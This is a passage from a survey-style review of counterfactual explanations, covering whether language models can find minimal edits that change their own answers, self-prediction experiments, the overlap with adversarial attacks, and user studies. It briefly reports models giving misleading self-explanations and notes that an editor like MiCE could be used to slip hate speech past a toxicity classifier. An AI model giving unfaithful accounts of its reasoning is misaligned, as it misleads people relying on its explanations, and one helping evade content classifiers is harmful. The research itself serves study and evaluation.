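Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success at the task, while Kalyvas and colleagues call size the strongest influence on the quality of these explanations. Much of the disagreement comes from the different model sizes they tested. The smallest model Mayne and colleagues tested has 27 billion parameters, and Kalyvas and colleagues found most of their improvement below that size. Their three models above it had flip rates between 82% and 95% with the plain prompt, which leaves little room for a trend.

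The income task also requires the model to find the point at which its answer would change, which the review task doesn't. To make a negative review positive, a model can replace "dull" with "engaging" and "failed" with "managed" without finding that point, because a strongly positive word is as easy to write as a mildly positive one. In the income data, the model has to choose a particular age, and its answer may change at 28 or at 41. It can use general knowledge about incomes to decide whether to raise or lower the age, but not to find the age at which its own answer changes.

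Kalyvas and colleagues measured the distance between each edit and the original but did not know the smallest distance that would have worked. Only Mayne and colleagues could compare each edit with the best possible one.

The flip rates are also weak evidence that a model can predict its own answers. In the plain prompt, Kalyvas and colleagues refer to "the classifier" without saying that this is the model doing the editing. A model that rewrites a bad review as a good one will change the answer of almost any competent classifier, including its own. Keeping the original classification in the conversation raised the average flip rate by only about 4 points. Kalyvas and colleagues did not measure whether a model's edits change its own answers more often than other models' answers, which would be a better test.

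Other results suggest that size doesn't always help. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, tested six models from the same two families with a prompt that asks for keywords before the edit. They mainly studied quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, but they also tested the original models. On sentence pairs with three possible labels, Qwen's flip rate was 65% at 7 billion parameters and 61% at 72 billion. On news items, it fell from 35% to 29%, while the average edit distance fell from 0.53 to 0.43 of the original length. This drop in both flip rate and edit size resembles the effect of the minimal prompt on the income data.

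In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' table, larger models mostly produce valid edits more often than smaller ones, although the researchers describe the opposite trend. With their plain prompt, the larger model of a family did better in 12 of 18 comparisons and worse in five.

### Newer models

Mayne and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and Kalyvas and colleagues used models from 2024, although they published in September 2026. All of these models are older than the ones in general use in late 2026, so the excess distances above may not describe current models.

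The nearest test on later models concerns explanations in free text. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model classified a record, such as a patient's, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted how the first would classify a similar record that differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is

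(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

which is the share of the second model's errors that the explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the score is 0.06/0.20 = 30%.

Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. Scores rose with size among the Qwen models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones. Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that size matters only up to "a modest capability threshold", which fits the levelling off in the film-review results.

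Some explanations were badly misleading. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. About 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on which model wrote them, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

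This experiment shows that an explanation can help someone predict a model's answers near a given input, but not that the model could identify the closest input at which its answer would change. An explanation that lists age as a factor may help with prediction even if it omits the age at which the decision would have changed.

### Can a model learn to predict itself?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored between 1.7 and 4.3 points higher, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack.

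Other experiments found no such advantage. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving in to a user who disagrees. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.04 with their actual behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models could read the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when they were asked the same thing about capable AI agents in general. The models seemed to be describing how AI assistants usually behave. Larger, more recent models were not detectably better at predicting themselves in particular.

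Training can improve these predictions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of cases in which they changed a prompt and measured the effect. In one, Gemma 3 misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed two of the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. Training models on such cases made them much better at predicting whether a new change to a prompt would alter their behaviour. However, a different model trained on the same cases predicted the behaviour just as well. The training therefore seems to have taught facts about a model that any observer could learn, rather than giving the model access to its own workings.

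In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from near zero to over 0.66, but these models still struggled to mention the influential words in their written explanations. Cheah and colleagues trained other versions by rewarding them for mentioning an inserted word only if it had changed the answer. In those versions, the correlation between a word's influence and its mention in the explanation also reached 0.66.

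Neither experiment asked for the smallest edit. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, came closer by training models to write counterfactuals that change exactly one word. Any valid one-word edit is minimal in size, since no edit can change fewer words. To make the training examples, they found the word whose removal most reduced the model's confidence, then had the model replace it with a word that suited the second most likely class.

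The study tested a 13-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 2 family, which was already old by then. Among edits that kept to the one-word limit, the share that changed the model's answer rose after training from 30% to 60% on tweets and from 5% to 42% on news items, but fell from 24% to 19% on sentence pairs. Some of the remaining failures may have been unavoidable, because many texts have no valid one-word edit.

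A simpler remedy is to let the model test each edit before offering it as an explanation. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models mostly fail to estimate what they would have decided on a different input, and proposes letting a model send that input to a fresh copy of itself. The method was designed to reduce bias, but a model could also use it to find counterfactuals. For the income data, it could classify nearby records in order of distance and stop at the first one that received the other answer. This would guarantee a closest counterfactual as long as the copy's answers were consistent, but longer texts would again have too many possible edits to test.

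## When the smallest change is a poor explanation

Even a search that tests every possible input can return a poor explanation. The closest counterfactual may exploit a flaw in the model, or describe a person unlike anyone in the data. It may stop working when the owner retrains the model, or it may be only one of several equally small changes.

### The same search as an attack

An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that makes a model err although the correct answer has not changed. In an image, the alteration can be too faint for a person to see. Many attackers search for the smallest change that alters a model's output, which is also how one finds the closest counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues call the output of DeepFool, a well-known attack on image classifiers, "a counterfactual by a different name".

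Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two kinds of method give the same answer. They assume that near the input, the model's score is a weighted sum of the features with weights **w**. The search minimizes the squared miss plus λ times the squared Euclidean distance, so here λ multiplies the distance. If the score must rise by *m*, the best change is

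*m***w** / (‖**w**‖² + λ)

where ‖**w**‖² is the sum of the squared weights. As λ shrinks towards zero, this approaches *m***w**/‖**w**‖², which reaches the target exactly. (The article gives another value of λ for an exact match, but that value does not satisfy its own formula.) DeepFool makes the same change when the target is the decision boundary. An attack by Carlini and Wagner moves the input in the same direction, and equally far if the attacker chooses the right setting.

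Suppose two features have weights 3 and 4, and the score must rise by 5 to reach the boundary. Then ‖**w**‖² is 25, and the smallest change is 5/25 × (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8), which raises the score by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. An attacker using DeepFool and a lender explaining a refusal would both find this change.

The match depends on the distance measure. Under the plain Manhattan distance, the smallest change raises only the second feature, by 1.25. Wachter and colleagues base one of their replies on this, saying that most attacks make small changes to many variables, whereas an explanation should change only a few.

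Their other reply is that altered images seem to lie slightly outside the "space of real images". They conclude that whether a counterfactual comes from a "possible world" matters at least as much as how close it is to the original. They concede that counterfactuals cannot reliably explain decisions about images until researchers can better describe which images are realistic.

### Separating explanations from attacks

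Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both replies. They counter the reply about distance by citing attacks by Su and colleagues, in which changing one pixel made the classifier choose a wrong class for most images. Such a change is as sparse as possible and often visible, but it explains nothing. Against the reply about possible worlds, they point out that manipulated images are common and that some adversarial images still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed.

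They attribute the difference to what the features mean to a reader. A sentence about income or age is informative, even if it reveals that the lender used an improper criterion, but a sentence about the brightness of one pixel is not. They conclude that explaining a network that works on raw pixels or characters requires finding meaningful concepts inside it.

Freiesleben (2020) disagrees in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, arguing that meaningful features do not prevent attacks. In his example, a bank's model uses the number of pets an applicant owns, and an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. He also argues that images can have useful counterfactuals. He describes altered pictures of handwritten digits that show a classifier relying on the lower-left stroke to tell a 6 from a 5, as a person would.

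Freiesleben instead separates the two by whether the model is wrong. An adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. He imagines a classifier that always gives the correct label. If we start with a picture of a 3, we can still find the most similar picture that it labels as a 9, and that picture is a counterfactual. But the classifier has no adversarial examples, because it never misclassifies anything.

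This test is clear when a correct answer exists. Browne and Swift note that a lender's model decides who gets a loan rather than predicting it, so no independent fact can show the decision to be wrong. It may then be impossible to tell whether a counterfactual is also adversarial.

### Synonyms and true but unhelpful edits

Suppose a text classifier labels "The film was dull" as negative and "The movie was dull" as positive. The one-word edit is as small as possible and reads naturally, so it would pass every check for size and fluency, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it about how the classifier judges reviews. The edit is adversarial by Freiesleben's test because the correct label is still negative.

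Ross and colleagues distinguish their method, MiCE, from attacks that preserve a text's meaning, such as paraphrasing. However, MiCE accepts any edit that produces the target class and doesn't check whether the correct label has changed. Ross and colleagues warn that someone could use MiCE to hide hate speech from a toxic language classifier.

One reply is that the edit still reveals something true about the model, since the classifier would have classified the review as positive if the writer had used "movie". This may be useless to the reviewer, but a developer would want to know it. It might also point to a pattern in the data. Freiesleben describes 2019 work by Ilyas and colleagues that traces adversarial examples to features that help predict the correct answer but that people don't use.

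A single edit cannot show whether "movie" matters in many reviews or only in this sentence. Answering that requires comparing many edits.

### What MiCE found about ratings

Ross and colleagues made such a comparison after noticing an odd edit. A film review praised the stories, characters and acting, and ended with the rating "7/10". MiCE changed only the rating, to "4/10", and the classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative.

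To find out whether ratings often mattered, they examined 902 edits that had changed at most 5% of a review. They divided each word's share of all removals by its share of all the words in the original reviews, and did the same for insertions. If a word made up 0.1% of the reviews but 2% of the removals, for example, MiCE removed it 20 times as often as its frequency would suggest. They left out words that occurred fewer than ten times. The table shows the five words with the highest ratios for removals and for insertions.

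| Direction of edit | Removed | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to positive | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 |
| Positive to negative | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |

Nine of the 20 entries are numbers. Ross and colleagues conclude that when a review includes a rating, the classifier may ignore everything else.

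The counts partly reflect the editor, because this version of MiCE had learned from the true labels which words go with each class. It would tend to write low ratings into negative reviews whatever the classifier did. Choosing only small edits also favours reviews where a shortcut was available. A developer could test the conclusion by changing only the rating in many reviews.

The edit from "7/10" to "4/10" is useful whether or not it counts as adversarial, which depends on the correct label for a review full of praise that ends in a low rating. People might disagree about that label, but the edit still showed that the classifier relies on the rating, and a developer could then investigate why. A larger edit that also replaced the praise with complaints would have hidden this reliance.

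### Changes that lead away from the data

The closest counterfactual can also combine ordinary values in a way that never occurs. Suppose a model predicts income from age and education, and the smallest change that moves a 19-year-old school leaver into the higher class is to add a doctorate. The training data include 19-year-olds and people with doctorates, but no 19-year-olds with doctorates. The model's output for such a person is a guess based on people who are quite different.

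Freiesleben explains why this is especially common with images. A 28-by-28-pixel picture of a digit has 784 pixels. Even if each could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ possible pictures, and the training data contain a tiny fraction of them. Training pictures from different classes are also far apart. A search for a nearby picture that the model classifies differently will therefore probably find one unlike the training pictures, and the model is unreliable on such pictures.

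He doubts Wachter and colleagues' suggestion that these pictures are usually unrealistic. Completely unrealistic pictures tend to be further from the original, and the dangerous ones are realistic pictures of a kind the model has not seen. He expects fewer problems with tables, because they have fewer features and simpler relationships between them. Changing only a few features also tends to preserve these relationships, although even one change can break them, as with the 19-year-old with a doctorate.

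Plausibility is how closely a counterfactual resembles inputs that could really occur. In 2019, Laugel and colleagues proposed a test that a counterfactual passes if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing the decision boundary. A counterfactual that fails lies in a pocket of the class that contains no such example.

FACE, a method Poyiadzi and colleagues published in 2020, uses the data during the search. It links similar records and treats links through regions with few records as longer. It then finds the shortest path from the applicant to a record with the desired class. For an applicant who earns £30,000, the path might pass through people who earn £34,000 and £39,000 and end at an approved applicant who earns £46,000. If £45,000 would have been enough, the suggested income is £1,000 higher than necessary, but it belongs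 to a real applicant.

Karimi and colleagues found that the nearest real person can be much farther from the applicant than the exact counterfactual is. Someone with an unusual record may not resemble any approved applicant.

Plausible counterfactuals can still overlap with adversarial attacks. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare an explanation method, C-CHVAE, with an attack called NAE. Both use a generative model that turns short lists of numbers into inputs resembling the data, and both look for the smallest change to the list that alters the classifier's output. If they use the same generative model and no features are fixed, the two methods solve the same problem. In the experiments, their results were more similar to each other than those of the other methods were. A plausible counterfactual may look real even though its correct label is the same as the original's.

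An implausible counterfactual still describes the model accurately, so it may help a developer find where the model extrapolates badly. But it is poor evidence of what the model learned from the data, and poor advice for an applicant.

### When the lender retrains the model

The closest counterfactual lies at the decision boundary or just beyond it, so a small shift in the boundary can make it invalid. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income of at least £45,000 and tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that £45,000 would have been enough. A year later, the applicant earns £45,000, but the lender has retrained its model on newer data and the threshold is now £45,600, so it refuses the loan again.

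If the threshold is equally likely to rise or fall, an applicant who just meets the old one has a 50% chance of refusal, however small the change. Exceeding the old threshold by a margin can greatly reduce this risk. The table is based on threshold changes that are assumed to follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of £1,000.

| Income in the explanation | Rise from £30,000 | Chance that it is still enough |
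|---|---|---|
| £45,000 | £15,000 | 50% |
| £46,000 | £16,000 | 84% |
| £47,000 | £17,000 | 98% |

Making the rise 13% larger increases the chance of approval from 50% to 98%. In the earlier example with weights of 3 and 4, each extra point of score adds 0.2 to the Euclidean distance. In a model whose score rose more slowly, the same margin would require a larger change.

Some methods add a margin to the smallest change. In 2021, Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju proposed searching for a change that works even under the least favourable model in a set of possible updates. If the lender's threshold could rise to at most £47,000, this approach would give a target income of £47,000. The set is hard to choose. If it is too small, the explanation may still fail, and if it is too large, people will make bigger changes than they need to.

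Research on adversarial attacks also supports the use of a margin. Freiesleben cites findings that adversarial examples further from the decision boundary are more likely to fool other models. For text, MMiCE's preference for edits well past the boundary might also help those edits survive retraining, although Benoit Cea did not design it for that purpose.

The original explanation is still true after retraining, because an income of £45,000 would have been enough under the model that made the decision. Wachter and colleagues offer counterfactuals as guidance on future decisions only "based on the current decision-making model". A lender could tell the applicant that £45,000 would have been enough this time and that £47,000 would be a safer goal.

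Freiesleben warns against accepting counterfactuals that are close but not the closest, because they may include a change, such as a different gender, that made no difference to the decision. A margin avoids this problem if it only enlarges changes that were already necessary.

### Choosing among equally small changes

Several counterfactuals can tie for the smallest change. In *Ranking counterfactual explanations*, Lim, Prade and Richard (2025) propose a way to choose between them. Their method searches only the records in a table of categorical data, and finds those with a different label that differ from the original in the fewest features.

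When several records differ from the original in the same number of features, *k*, one method breaks the tie by measuring each record's "counterfactual power". This is the number of records within *k* changes of it that have a different label. A record with high power could therefore serve as a counterfactual for many of its neighbours.

The example uses invented records modelled on data from COMPAS, a tool American courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Five of the eight records determine the result.

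| Person | Sex | Age | Race | Charge | Repeat offender | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | male | under 25 | Caucasian | misdemeanour | no | medium |
| *b* | female | under 25 | African | misdemeanour | no | low |
| *d* | female | under 25 | Asian | felony | no | medium |
| *f* | female | under 25 | Caucasian | felony | no | medium |
| *g* | female | over 45 | Caucasian | misdemeanour | no | low |

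Persons *b* and *g* each differ from *a* in two features, so they tie. Three people with a different risk level (*a*, *d* and *f*) are within two changes of *b*, but only *a* and *f* are within two changes of *g*. The method therefore chooses *b*, and the explanation is that *a* would have had a low risk score if he had been an African woman.

Neither option is useful advice for *a*, because both require changing characteristics he can't alter. The ranking depends on how many neighbours a counterfactual covers, not on whether anyone could act on it. Lim and colleagues say users can adapt the method to exclude protected or irrelevant features.

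They tested it on 12 real datasets with between 6 and 32 features. Each record had at least two smallest counterfactuals on average, and six on a chess dataset. They then drew 100 samples of 1,000 records from each dataset. Usually, more than 80% of the records had a single counterfactual with the highest power. The second-highest power was on average at least 20% lower than the highest, as when one counterfactual covers ten records and the next covers eight.

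The winners also usually scored better than randomly chosen smallest counterfactuals on three measures of quality, though no people judged the explanations. The test partly favors the winners by design, because capacity is the counterfactual power divided by the number of records within the same distance, and universality is identical to capacity when there are only two classes. The third measure, typicality, is more independent because it is the share of the counterfactual's own class that lies within that distance.

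Lim and colleagues also created datasets with 20 features, of which only two, three, four or six determined the label. On average, the winning counterfactuals changed less than 60% of the relevant features. The researchers take this as a sign that the explanations do not focus mainly on relevant features, but the figure does not measure that. If four features are relevant and changing one is enough to change the prediction, a perfect explanation changes only 25% of them. A better measure would have been the share of changed features that were relevant.

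There is still good reason to expect irrelevant changes. Each feature had three possible values, so about 3.5 billion different records were possible, but the largest sample had only 20,000. If the records are spread evenly, the nearest one with a different label will typically differ in about five features, even if changing one would have been enough. Limiting the search to real records makes the counterfactuals plausible, but they may change many more features than are needed to change the model's prediction.

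A typical case has only two to six ties, so an explanation could list them all. A ranking is more useful when there are too many to list or when there is room for only one.

### Requirements that cannot all be met

Some weaknesses remain no matter how one measures distance or breaks ties. Amgoud and Cooper define nine requirements, or axioms, for counterfactual explanations and identify seven combinations of these that no method can always satisfy. They also show that the axioms lead to five types of explanation.

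Their outings classifier from the opening section illustrates the types. These are all its recommendations.

| Temperature | Friend likes climbing | Friend likes reading | Friend likes skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

Necessary reasons are the values that keep an input in its class, and sufficient reasons are values that would move it to another. The examples below, except those in the first row, concern a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, for which the classifier recommends the mountain.

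| Type of reason | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | every input in the class has these values | every beach trip is on a hot day |
| Local necessary | replacing these values with any others changes this decision | any temperature other than mild |
| Global sufficient | no input with these values is in the class | a freezing day with a climber |
| Sceptical sufficient | the same, using only values that this input lacks | a friend who likes reading |
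| Credulous sufficient | switching to these values changes this decision if all else stays the same | a freezing day |

The last type, the credulous reason, gives the weakest guarantee. A freezing day changes the recommendation for a climber but not for a skier, who would still go to the mountain. Amgoud and Cooper prove that every method that minimizes a distance, including that of Wachter and colleagues, produces credulous reasons, as do methods that find minimum-size or irreducible changes. Using a different distance may select a different credulous reason, but that reason still won't be a general rule.

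A light with two switches shows why a stronger guarantee is not always available. Suppose the light is on when both switches are in the same position, and both are now down. We would like an explanation that satisfies three axioms:

- *Success*: there is always an explanation.
- *Novelty*: it contains only values that the input does not already have.
- *Strong validity*: every input with those values is in a different class.

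The only new values are "first switch up" and "second switch up". Neither guarantees that the light is off, because the light is on when both switches are up. The two values together fail for the same reason. So no explanation can satisfy all three axioms, even though flipping either switch would turn the light off.

Novelty also conflicts with what Amgoud and Cooper call equivalence, the requirement that everyone with the same decision receive the same explanation. In the same example, the light is on when both switches are down and when both are up. Under novelty, the explanation can mention only "up" positions in the first case and only "down" positions in the second, so the two cases can share only an empty explanation.

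Dropping novelty makes a guarantee possible. "First switch down and second switch up" always means the light is off, but it repeats a value the input already has. With many features, such an explanation might have to describe almost the whole input. Requiring both novelty and strong validity leaves some decisions without an explanation.

A guarantee is also harder to check. Confirming a credulous reason takes one run of the classifier on the changed input. Confirming a global or sceptical sufficient reason requires showing that no input with the stated values remains in the original class. Amgoud and Cooper prove that this check is co-NP-complete when the classifier is a logical formula with yes-or-no features. One exception refutes the guarantee, but unless P = NP, no fast method can always confirm that there are none.

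## Whether minimal changes help the people who read them

Researchers have run few experiments on whether people benefit from small changes. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations. Only 36 of the papers reported any test with users, and about 7% compared one method with another. The experiments suggest that small changes can help people learn how to get better results from a model, although people who make counterfactuals themselves tend to make larger changes. Neither finding shows that someone could make a small change in real life.

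### What the psychology supports

Researchers often defend minimality by pointing to how people explain things to one another. Ross and colleagues give two such reasons for keeping MiCE's edits small. They say that altering only a small part of a text makes the explanation easier to understand, citing Alvarez-Melis, Vaughan and colleagues' *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) and Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They also say that people who explain an event mention only a few of its causes, citing a 2017 chapter by the psychologist Denis Hilton.

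Alvarez-Melis and colleagues list minimality among five properties that explanations should have. They define it as preferring the simpler of two explanations when all else is equal. They took the properties from earlier writing on explanation and did not test them on people. Their method calculates how strongly each part of the input favours one class over another and shows the reader only the strongest parts, without changing the input, so "minimal" here means a short list.

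The research that Miller reviews is also mainly about short lists. Psychologists have often used a story about a fatal car accident. The story takes only a few paragraphs to tell, but Hilton's diagram of it contains more than 20 events and 30 causes. That is far too many to mention, so people select a few. Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about a woman who had gained weight and felt tired and sick. Participants preferred a single explanation, that she was pregnant, to a combination of three, that she had stopped exercising, had mononucleosis and had a stomach virus. Tania Lombrozo later found that people tended to choose a single cause even when figures showed that a combination was more likely, although the figures weakened this preference.

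These results favour explanations with few causes, so at most they support sparsity. They don't show whether a counterfactual should raise an applicant's income to £45,000 or £60,000, because both versions mention one cause. Other studies in the same review count against even sparsity. Leddo and colleagues asked why Fred went to a restaurant, and participants rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" above either reason alone. Kulesza and colleagues gave people explanations of a song recommender. People least liked the explanations that were correct but left out some of the causes, and they asked for clarification of these more often.

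The closest the review comes to direct evidence for counting changes is research on blame. Chockler and Halpern define a cause's responsibility for an event as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before removing that cause would prevent the event. In the "or" system from the opening section, removing A₁ prevents the event only if A₂ is already gone, so *N* is 1 and A₁ has a responsibility of 1/2. In the "and" system, removing A₁ is enough, so *N* is 0 and its responsibility is 1.

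Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested Chockler and Halpern's measure with teams of people who counted triangles in a picture. A team won or lost based on how accurate its combined answers were, and participants then rated how responsible each player was. A version of the measure predicted these ratings better than one based on how far each player's count was from the truth. In this game, the number of changes mattered more than the size of each player's error. This again supports sparsity over closeness, but it concerns how people assign blame, not what they learn from an explanation.

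### Which changes people imagine

When people imagine how an event could have turned out differently, they don't choose a change just because it is small. Kahneman and Tversky devised a story in which a truck hits Mr Jones's car as he drives home. In one version he takes an unusual route, and in another he leaves work early. Participants completed a sentence beginning "if only", and they tended to undo the unusual detail in their version. When they had to take the side of the truck driver's family, they more often undid something the driver had done.

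People also tend to undo actions that someone controlled. Girotto and colleagues told participants about a man who came home too late to save his wife. A stop at a bar and three events outside his control had delayed him. Participants overwhelmingly undid the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence.

An applicant refused a loan might think first of a payment she forgot to make, even if the closest counterfactual is a slightly higher income. This would be a reason to select changes by kind as well as size.

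Some psychological evidence supports closeness itself. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, cite research in which people found an imagined event more plausible the more it resembled what had happened. "Plausible" here refers to a person's judgement, but designers of counterfactual methods usually use it to mean that a counterfactual resembles the data. The two senses can conflict, because the nearest record in the data may differ considerably from the case that needs explaining.

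### Learning from the closest change

Kuhl and colleagues tested which of the two kinds of plausibility helps people learn. In their online game, players look after a pack of aliens and must work out what to feed them. In each of 12 rounds, a player chooses up to six leaves from each of five plants. A decision tree then predicts a growth rate, which multiplies the size of the pack. After every second round, the player sees which choices would have given a better result.

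One group received the closest counterfactuals, and the other received what Kuhl and colleagues call plausible counterfactuals, which were taken from the decision tree's training data. The training data contained no more than a third of the possible combinations of leaves, so these counterfactuals could be further from the player's choice. The researchers expected the plausible ones to work better because they would show players what the data were like.

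The researchers recruited 100 people and excluded 26, mostly for careless or repetitive answers, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. The closest group had larger packs, by 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. If pack sizes follow a normal distribution, the round 12 lead puts the average member of the closest group ahead of about 86% of the plausible group.

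This advantage appeared only at the end of the game, and the difference over all 12 rounds was not statistically significant. The reported test values suggest that the researchers did not correct for comparing the groups in each of the 12 rounds. With that correction, only the lead in the last round would remain significant. Because each growth rate multiplies the previous pack size, that lead also reflects choices made in earlier rounds.

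A close counterfactual might help players see which plants matter in the game. Growth increases with the amount of plant 2, but only if the aliens also get one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. Suppose the decision tree has learned this rule exactly, and a player offers four leaves of plant 2, three of plant 4 and nothing else. Removing one leaf of plant 4 would improve the result, which draws the player's attention to plant 4. A successful combination from the training data might differ from the player's in all five plants, and the player could not tell which differences mattered.

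Kuhl and colleagues suggest other possible reasons. Larger differences may be harder to take in, and a near miss may motivate people to improve. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations.

Players who did better in the game could not explain the rule any better than the others. After the game, the players judged which plants were relevant and which were irrelevant, and rated the feedback.

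| Measure | Closest group | Plausible group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements about relevant plants, out of 5 | 2.85 | 3.21 |
| Correct judgements about irrelevant plants, out of 5 | 3.13 | 3.18 |
| Rating: the feedback helped me | 3.70 | 3.64 |
| Rating: I could make use of the feedback | 3.78 | 3.61 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Guessing would give 2.5 correct judgements on average, and only the plausible group did significantly better than that for the relevant plants. The closest counterfactuals therefore seem to have helped people act successfully without improving their conscious understanding of the model.

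The result may not carry over to familiar subjects. Kuhl and colleagues point out that players had no prior knowledge of what aliens eat, so they couldn't judge whether one diet was more realistic than another. A loan applicant would immediately see that an explanation describing a 19-year-old with a doctorate was unrealistic.

### How people correct a misread digit

Delaney and colleagues asked people to make counterfactuals instead of reading them. In their study, 42 computer science students used a digital pen and eraser to edit each of 50 images of handwritten digits that a neural network had misread. A student might see a 5 that the network had read as a 3 and have to edit it to help the network read it correctly. Half of the students received only this instruction, while the other half also had to make the smallest changes possible.

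The researchers compared the students' edits with those of four methods. Min-Edit is their name for the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues. CEM-PN and VLK also search for small changes but penalize images unlike the training data. Revise searches among images that a generative model can produce.

The students' edits were significantly larger than those of Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK by both Manhattan and Euclidean distance. Revise's edits were larger than the students' by Manhattan distance and about the same size by Euclidean distance. Students told to make the smallest changes made smaller edits than the other students, but Delaney and colleagues report that these were still larger than the machine-generated ones.

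The students tended to turn the image into a clear example of the correct digit. The network's average confidence in the correct class was 0.94 for their edits, compared with 0.62 for Min-Edit and 0.33 for Revise. In a pilot study, five students edited 30 quick drawings of objects. They added rotor blades to a helicopter that the network had misclassified as a mushroom, whereas the methods that produced an answer changed a few pixels. In both studies, people added marks more often than they erased them, so a method that can only remove things could not make the most common kind of human edit.

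Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer explanations close to a typical member of the other class. But their experiments recorded what people drew, not which explanations they would choose or learn from. The published procedure includes no feedback from the network, so the students could not find out how small a change would work, and drawing an unmistakable 5 was safest. The students were also asked to help the program, which they could take as a request to repair the image rather than show where the network had gone wrong.

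For each image, the researchers averaged all the students' versions and compared the result with each method's output. Averaging does not explain the students' larger distances from the original, because the average can't be further from the original than the students' versions are on average. However, averaging smooths out the peculiarities of individual drawings, which may have made the students' edits seem more typical of the digit than they were.

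### Ratings of central-bank sentences

For text, the evidence is mostly ratings. *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification* (Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem, 2025) uses sentences from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. A classifier labels each sentence as hawkish (favouring tighter monetary policy), dovish (favouring looser policy) or neutral.

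They compared Polyjuice, described earlier, with two other editors. PPLM steers a language model towards the target class as it generates text. RELITC hides the words that most influenced the classifier's prediction and fills the gaps one word at a time.

Native English speakers rated the fluency of edits to 100 sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. Central-bank employees rated edits to five of the sentences for fluency and plausibility. A plausible edit had to resemble real central-bank text and express the intended policy. The table also shows each editor's average normalized edit distance and flip rate over the whole test set.

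| Editor | Edit distance | Flip rate | Fluency, lay raters | Fluency, experts | Plausibility, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELITC | 0.14 | 74% | 3.43 | 3.90 | 2.12 |
| Polyjuice | 0.31 | 34% | 3.40 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| PPLM | 0.69 | 51% | 2.86 | 2.26 | 1.83 |

Dobiczek and colleagues conclude that both lay raters and experts prefer methods that make minimal changes, but the ratings support only the narrower claim that smaller edits tend to be more fluent. An edit that leaves most of a well-written sentence unchanged also keeps most of its fluency. This effect is small among the lay raters, who gave RELITC and Polyjuice almost the same score although Polyjuice's edits were twice as large. The correlation between edit distance and their ratings was −0.21, so edit distance accounts for only about 4% of the variation in those ratings. The experts' correlation was stronger, at −0.56, but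 it is based on edits to only five sentences.

The experts' plausibility ratings were not clearly related to edit distance. The experts rated Polyjuice highest, not RELITC, and all three editors averaged below 3, the midpoint of the scale.

Their comments help to explain why. RELITC and PPLM had learned specialist terms but often misused them. One original sentence ends with the claim that the expansion in economic activity "is still robust". RELITC replaced the expansion with "the impact of the response". The edit is small and grammatical, but one expert found it too vague to tell what it was meant to convey. Polyjuice made irrelevant changes and grammatical errors, but used fewer specialist terms. Dobiczek and colleagues suggest that an editor that avoids such terms may be better for specialist fields.

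Both groups rated unsuccessful edits as well as successful ones. When none of an editor's five attempts reached the target class, the researchers picked one at random. Polyjuice failed for about two-thirds of the sentences, so many of the rated texts were not valid counterfactuals. The study also doesn't show whether small edits help people understand the classifier, because no one had to predict how it would label another sentence.

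### Liking an explanation and understanding a model

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand, contest and change a decision. Ratings provide little evidence of whether an explanation does any of these, because people can like an explanation without learning from it.

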